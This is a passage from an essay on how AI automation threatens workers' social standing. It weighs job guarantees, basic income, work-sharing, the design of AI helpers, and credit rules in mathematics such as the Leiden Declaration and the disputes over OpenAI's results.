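A job guarantee is the only one of these remedies aimed directly at the loss of a respected role and of being needed. It may not restore either if everyone knows that a machine could do the work. Suppose a machine could translate a hospital's letters equally well for $10,000 a year less than the hospital pays its translator, and the government pays the difference to keep the translator on. The translator still has a job, but the subsidy shows that the hospital would otherwise choose the machine. Colleagues might come to see the translator as receiving help rather than giving it.

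Jon Elster (1988), in *Is There (or Should There Be) a Right to Work?*, argued that people gain self-respect from work only if others value what they produce, so a government that created jobs to give people self-respect would defeat its own purpose. The results from Marienthal count somewhat against this, because participants knew why their jobs existed and still felt more valued by their friends. But their friends may have been glad for them without admiring their work, which would fit the lack of any clear effect on status in the randomised comparison.

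The status a guaranteed job gives probably depends on the kind of work. Michaela P., a participant in the Marienthal programme, did a paid internship in the office of a funeral parlour, and her employer noticed that she could paint. She now has a permanent job there that includes painting urns. Customers presumably pay for the urns because they like them, so her position no longer looks like charity. Support for elderly residents could also keep its prestige, since someone who wants a visitor may not accept a machine instead. A job typing records that software could type would have neither advantage.

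It would be a poor solution for a government to keep quiet about machines being able to do the guaranteed jobs, because workers would find out, and those who had believed they were needed might feel humiliated. A more honest approach would be to create jobs in which human involvement is part of what people want. There may not be enough of these jobs for everyone, and like other guaranteed jobs they could make people dependent on the state, a danger Chan and colleagues raise about public employment in the Gulf.

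### Income, meaning and what the state should honour

In *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, Susskind (2023) separates two problems that a society without enough work would face. It would have to provide people with an income, and it would have to help them find meaning if work no longer did so. Basic income and a job guarantee would both provide an income, so the choice between them depends largely on whether people can find meaning outside paid work. If they can, cash leaves them free to look for it, and if not, they need jobs. Susskind doesn't choose between the two policies, but points out that many people already find meaning in unpaid care and volunteering.

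Susskind does not treat standing as a separate problem from meaning, though the answer for standing could be different. A man who looks after his father may find this deeply meaningful while his former colleagues think less of him for not having a job. But such attitudes can change. Susskind notes that in ancient Thebes, having to work for a living lowered a person's standing, and people were barred from public office unless they had kept out of trade for ten years. The Thebans who avoided trade relied on other people to do the work, however, so the example shows only that respect for work can disappear, not that everyone can be respected without it.

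Liberal philosophers often hold that the state should stay neutral about what makes a life good. Susskind argues that this becomes impossible when work is scarce. A government that guarantees jobs treats work as better than leisure, and one that pays people to do as they like treats leisure as better than work. Governments would face the same difficulty with social standing, because any public honour for carers or artists ranks their activities above others.

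In an earlier book, *A World Without Work* (2020), Susskind did favour one remedy, a conditional basic income that would require recipients without jobs to contribute to their community in other ways. He worried that people would resent supporting others who seemed to give nothing back. The condition could also protect recipients' standing, because neighbours would know they were doing something useful. But officials would have to decide what counted as a contribution, and people required to do good works for money might earn less admiration than volunteers. Nobody appears to have tested such a scheme as a response to automation.

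### Shorter weeks, care and volunteering

Sharing out the remaining work could let more people keep a respected role. If 100 people work 40 hours a week, the same hours would employ 125 people for 32 hours each. At the same hourly wage, each of the original workers would lose a fifth of their pay. If everyone's hours fell together, nobody would fall behind colleagues by working less. But sharing hours does not create more senior posts, and it cannot save jobs in which a machine costs less than a person for every hour of work.

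Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations that reduced hours without reducing pay (*Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being*, 2025). Burnout fell and job satisfaction rose, with no similar change at 12 comparison companies. The organisations volunteered, so they were probably the ones where a shorter week was easiest to introduce. The trials also gave existing employees more free time rather than sharing their work with people without jobs. No trial seems to have tested whether work-sharing protects the standing of people displaced by machines.

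Governments could instead try to raise the standing of unpaid work. Britain and Germany already count some years of caring for children towards a state pension, which recognises that carers contribute but is hardly visible to their neighbours. Public awards would be more visible and cost very little. They need not be positional, since a town can honour all its volunteer firefighters.

Some experimental evidence suggests that volunteers care about such recognition. Jana Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, studied about 4,000 new volunteer editors of the German-language Wikipedia. A randomly chosen group received a public award with no money attached, and the share still active the following month rose by 20%. These volunteers had chosen the work and were not trying to replace a lost career. No trial seems to have tested whether an award or other official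 recognition makes a displaced worker's friends and former colleagues respect unpaid work as much as the old job.

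## Designing AI systems and rules of credit to protect standing

Some remedies need no new tax or public programme. Employers can choose AI tools that help only when asked, and can decide who sees comparisons between workers and machines. Professions can decide who gets credit for work that a machine helped to produce. There is a little experimental evidence on how the tools should behave, and much less on rules about credit.

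### Help that nobody asked for

Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time American workers to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In some versions the workers asked for help, and in others the helper offered it unasked. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Participants then responded to statements measuring self-threat, such as "This helper makes me question my competence".

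People felt more self-threat when ChatGPT offered help unasked than when they had requested it, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations for Taylor, a colleague, because people felt very little threat when they had asked Taylor for help. Asking ChatGPT was about half a standard deviation more threatening than asking Taylor, but unrequested offers from the two were about equally threatening.

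Harari and Amir suggest that people can return a colleague's favour but not an AI's. Some participants may also have felt that using ChatGPT was lazy. Either way, a junior engineer who asks Claude instead of a colleague may avoid owing anyone deference but still feel less competent.

In a second experiment, 571 workers imagined an AI add-on for PowerPoint that either waited for a request, offered help and asked for permission, or sent a draft presentation without asking. The offer and the unrequested draft each caused about 0.3 standard deviations more self-threat than waiting did. Asking for permission was no less threatening than going ahead, so a confirmation button may do little for users' self-regard.

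*The New Social Image* (Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian, 2026) also examined how colleagues see a person who works with AI. In the study, 50 people watched four videos of a meeting in which an AI called TAI talked to a team lead through a speaker on the table. TAI was either competent or incompetent, and either waited for questions or joined in unasked. Half of the participants, who supervised people in their real jobs, answered as if they were the team lead, and the other half answered as team members.

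When TAI was competent, the lead's job seemed much less motivating if TAI took the initiative. The job's score on an index of motivating features, such as autonomy and variety, fell from 50 to 22 among those answering as the lead and from 41 to 18 among those answering as team members. When TAI was incompetent, its initiative made much less difference.

People answering as the lead felt better about the situation when TAI was competent, but those answering as team members felt worse. One person answering as a team member said the lead "doesn't seem to have many ideas or solutions himself" and so had to consult TAI. This result bears most directly on standing because it concerns other people's opinions. A useful AI may make someone feel more capable while lowering their colleagues' opinion of them. Having the AI wait to be asked may not prevent this if colleagues can see the person asking.

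Both studies used imagined scenarios, and neither measured how well anyone worked. People might mind less after using a tool every day for a year, or mind more if a promotion depended on the presentation. Fifty people is a small sample. The scripts also make it hard to separate initiative from bad manners, because the competent, proactive TAI interrupted the lead and finished his sentences, which would undermine a manager even if a human assistant did it.

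### Design choices and their costs

Giving help only on request is the best supported choice, though it has been tested only in imagined scenarios. But people don't always know when they need help. Suppose a hospital translator makes ten mistakes in a month and has doubts about six of them. A machine that waits to be asked can correct six at most, while one that checks every letter might correct all ten. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Xu and colleagues in which people anonymising videos worked faster and missed less with an AI that made many suggestions than with one that made only its highest-confidence suggestions.

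A hospital could compromise by letting the machine interrupt about a wrong dose but not about style. Harari and Amir propose a similar approach in which users choose how much initiative an AI may take for each kind of task, but they did not test it.

Designers could also leave the final contribution to a person. The experiments tested only a weak version of this. Participants who could accept or refuse the AI's offer still felt threatened, and the team lead approved the final decision in every video, even the one in which participants described him as "TAI's assistant". Letting people write the final version or make the final diagnosis themselves might protect their standing better, but neither study tested it. It could also reduce accuracy. If a machine gets 95 of 100 diagnoses right and a doctor overrules it in ten cases, six where the machine was right and four where the doctor was, the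 number of correct diagnoses falls to 93.

Another untested option is to show workers privately how they compare with a machine instead of publishing the results. The research on stress hormones and audiences gives some reason to expect this to help. But privacy would mainly protect a worker's standing with others, because the worker would still know the score. It would also make it harder for colleagues to see whose methods to copy and for managers to see which work to give to the machine.

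These experiments did not test separate leaderboards for people and machines either. Separate leaderboards might stop some people from counting the machine as a rival, though probably not someone who felt as Lee Sedol did about AlphaGo. A separate list does not reduce output by itself, but it could if customers consulted only the human list and hired its top translator for work a machine would do better.

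### When discretion becomes deception

Private scores and separate leaderboards may seem to hide that machines outperform people. Concealing what a machine can do might keep workers feeling needed, but only by misinforming them. They might spend years training for work that is about to disappear. Patients would have an even stronger reason to object if a hospital concealed that software missed fewer tumours than its doctors.

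A true comparison between people and machines need not always be displayed, as long as those who need it can easily get it. A running club can publish its members' times without printing the speed of a car beside them. Private scores seem acceptable if workers can see their own results and patients can find out how the machine compares with the department as a whole. A separate human leaderboard seems acceptable if it links to the one for machines.

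### Human-only categories

Chess kept its human ranking by barring engines from human contests. The same rule can work elsewhere if organisers can check who did the work and the audience cares. It suits a live piano competition, where everyone can see the pianist, better than a prize for novels. Readers may care a great deal who wrote a book, but organisers can't supervise years of writing at home.

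Mathematical research has the same problem, so the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) relies on public promises. Members commit not to work for commercial AI companies and not to publish AI-generated mathematical texts. They can also join a caucus for those who do not use AI in their research. According to the association's *Members* page, 532 of its 808 members have joined the caucus.

A public pledge makes cheating more embarrassing if it comes out, but no easier to detect. The caucus also doesn't rank its members, so a hiring committee learns that a candidate claims to work without AI, but not how good the candidate is.

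### The Leiden Declaration

Many mathematicians will keep using AI, so the profession also needs rules for those who do. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) proposes some. A working group wrote it after a conference at Leiden University, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. The declaration's *Signatories* page lists 4,440 names.

The working group wants every paper to include a section disclosing which automated tools the authors used. Authors should take full responsibility for the proofs and citations, including any an AI produced. They should try to find and credit the earlier work behind an AI's answer, and say so in print if they can't. Credit should go only to people, not automated systems.

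Disclosing AI use helps others understand what a person's rank is based on. Suppose two candidates for a post have each published four papers. One found all the proofs alone, while the other got them from an AI and explained them beautifully. Either may deserve the job, but for different reasons, and without disclosure the committee cannot tell which candidate did what.

Reserving authorship for people keeps machines out of the ranking, but it can also give people too much credit. If someone types one question and an AI finds the proof, that person is the only possible author. The rule therefore depends on authors being honest about what the AI contributed.

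Writers can disclose their use of AI in great detail. In *Letter to young mathematicians*, Slijepcevic (2026) explained that he wrote the first draft himself and sharpened it with Claude, and linked to the draft and the entire conversation. Readers can check what he contributed, but a committee with 100 applicants could not read that much about every paper.

### Credit for young researchers' work

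Credit matters most to people who don't yet have a reputation. In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, began a project with Maryna Viazovska, a winner of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. They wanted to translate her proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions into a form a computer could check. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) describes how the company Math Inc. contributed to the project and then stopped communicating. Early in 2026 Hariharan learned that the company had decided to complete the formal proof with its AI agent, Gauss, to show what the agent could do.

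The AI system Gauss relied on almost two years of planning and groundwork by a team of mostly early-career researchers. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so the finished code was worth little in itself. The team had wanted to understand the mathematics better and to build a library that others could use. If the company behind Gauss had announced a success for AI alone, the researchers would have lost credit and might have had no incentive to tidy up the AI's long-winded code.

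Prominent members of the community helped the team respond. Math Inc. then cooperated on crediting the team in its announcements and promised to work openly with them to improve the code. This was a fairly good outcome, but it came from negotiation. Students without a Fields medallist or influential friends on their side might have got less.

Established researchers have had similar disputes. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten results on mathematical problems. Its press release said there had been no progress on the main result for any of these problems for at least a decade. Howlett's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports complaints from experts that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without properly citing them. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University argued that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised his research. Francesco Fournier-Facio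 of the University of Cambridge thought the company's mathematicians had done their best to attribute ideas in the paper, and blamed the company's publicity. OpenAI later corrected the press release.

Far more people read a press release than a list of references, so a researcher cited in a paper may still appear to have contributed nothing if the press release omits them. The Leiden working group therefore wants mathematicians to publish results in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings or books, with press releases only in a supporting role.

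A dispute in September was harder for any citation rule to settle. Tristan Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had pursued its result on fluid flow after learning about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge. According to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026), the company said it had not accessed their user data but could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. If the company cannot trace such an influence, neither can an author who uses the model. The Leiden rules would require the author to disclose that uncertainty, but would not establish whom to credit.

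Buckmaster also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because he worked for Anthropic. Accounts of those conversations differ, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). A rule that reserves authorship for people would not settle a dispute about which people should be listed as authors.

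Companies can also ignore the rules more easily than young mathematicians can. A graduate student who cannot publish in journals may never get an academic job, but OpenAI can attract attention without them. In a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists complained that rushed announcements left no time to cite earlier work. Less than a month later, OpenAI released hundreds more papers at once. It disclosed that it had given its model about 4,000 problems to obtain these results (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). This disclosure makes the model's successes easier to judge, but it doesn't credit the people whose ideas the model used.

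### When nobody can detect AI use

Disclosure rules work badly when researchers lose credit for admitting they used AI and can safely lie about it. People often think less of colleagues who use AI, which gives researchers a reason to hide it. Suppose a hiring committee gives 10 points for an unaided paper and 4 for a paper with disclosed AI help. A mathematician working without AI writes one paper a year and earns 10 points. A mathematician using AI writes three, and earns 12 points by disclosing the help or 30 by lying about it.

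The lie also harms people who work alone. If authors secretly had help with half of the papers they called unaided, a committee that knew this might value each of those papers at only 7 points, halfway between 10 and 4. At least one of the early-career mathematicians surveyed already feared this kind of suspicion.

Committees could rely more on work they can supervise, such as a lecture followed by an hour of questions at a blackboard. This would test whether candidates understand their own papers, but it would favour people who think quickly in front of an audience. Alternatively, a committee could give 10 points for every good paper, whether or not the author used AI. Nobody would have a reason to lie about using AI, but someone who wrote three good papers a year with it would earn 30 points, while someone who wrote one alone would earn 10. The ranking would no longer measure what people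 can do unaided.

### Whom the rules keep out

Critics suspect that experts want such rules to preserve a world in which they did well. Slijepcevic, a professor in Zagreb who also runs a company, sees in recent declarations and open letters "at times an instinct to turn the clock back". Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections will not hold up over time, because ideas of what counts as a valid proof have changed many times. Nguyen works for a company that sells AI, but he is right about the history. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, argues that the mathematical community has not taken good care of its students and ideas. If the old system treated young people badly, protecting everyone's place in it is a poor goal.

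Rules against AI could also exclude people whom it would help. AI raised output most among the least skilled customer support agents, and it might be as useful to a mathematician who writes poor English or has no expert nearby to ask. If this mathematician found a proof unaided and had an AI write it up, publishing that text would break the Association for Human Mathematics' pledge. A rival whose English-speaking co-author did the writing would break no rule and have nothing to disclose. Rules that cover help from machines but not from colleagues favour people in well-staffed departments. Having everyone describe all the substantial help they received would be fairer, though more tedious.

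The Leiden working group took some of this into account. It asks mathematicians to welcome people from other fields and explain the profession's standards to them. It also warns that rewarding AI use for its own sake would disadvantage researchers who cannot get the tools or who object to the companies that make them. Having no rules would therefore also favour some people.

Changing what earns credit would change how experts rank against each other. The Fields medallists described solving problems as only a means to understanding. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) objected that many good mathematicians, including himself, do not fit that description, and that some care mainly about solving problems. (OpenAI has given Gowers free access to some of its models but has never paid him.) If committees followed the medallists and gave more credit for explanation,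 gifted expositors would gain standing, while problem solvers, whom AI has already hurt, would lose more of it.

The complaint about exclusion is more convincing against bans on AI than against disclosure of its use. A ban favours people who trained before AI and can manage without it. Disclosure probably helps them less, because their reputations rest on work from before 2026 and would survive without it. Newcomers have no such record, and honest disclosure would let them start one. A human-only prize need not exclude newcomers either, as long as employers don't reserve jobs for its winners.
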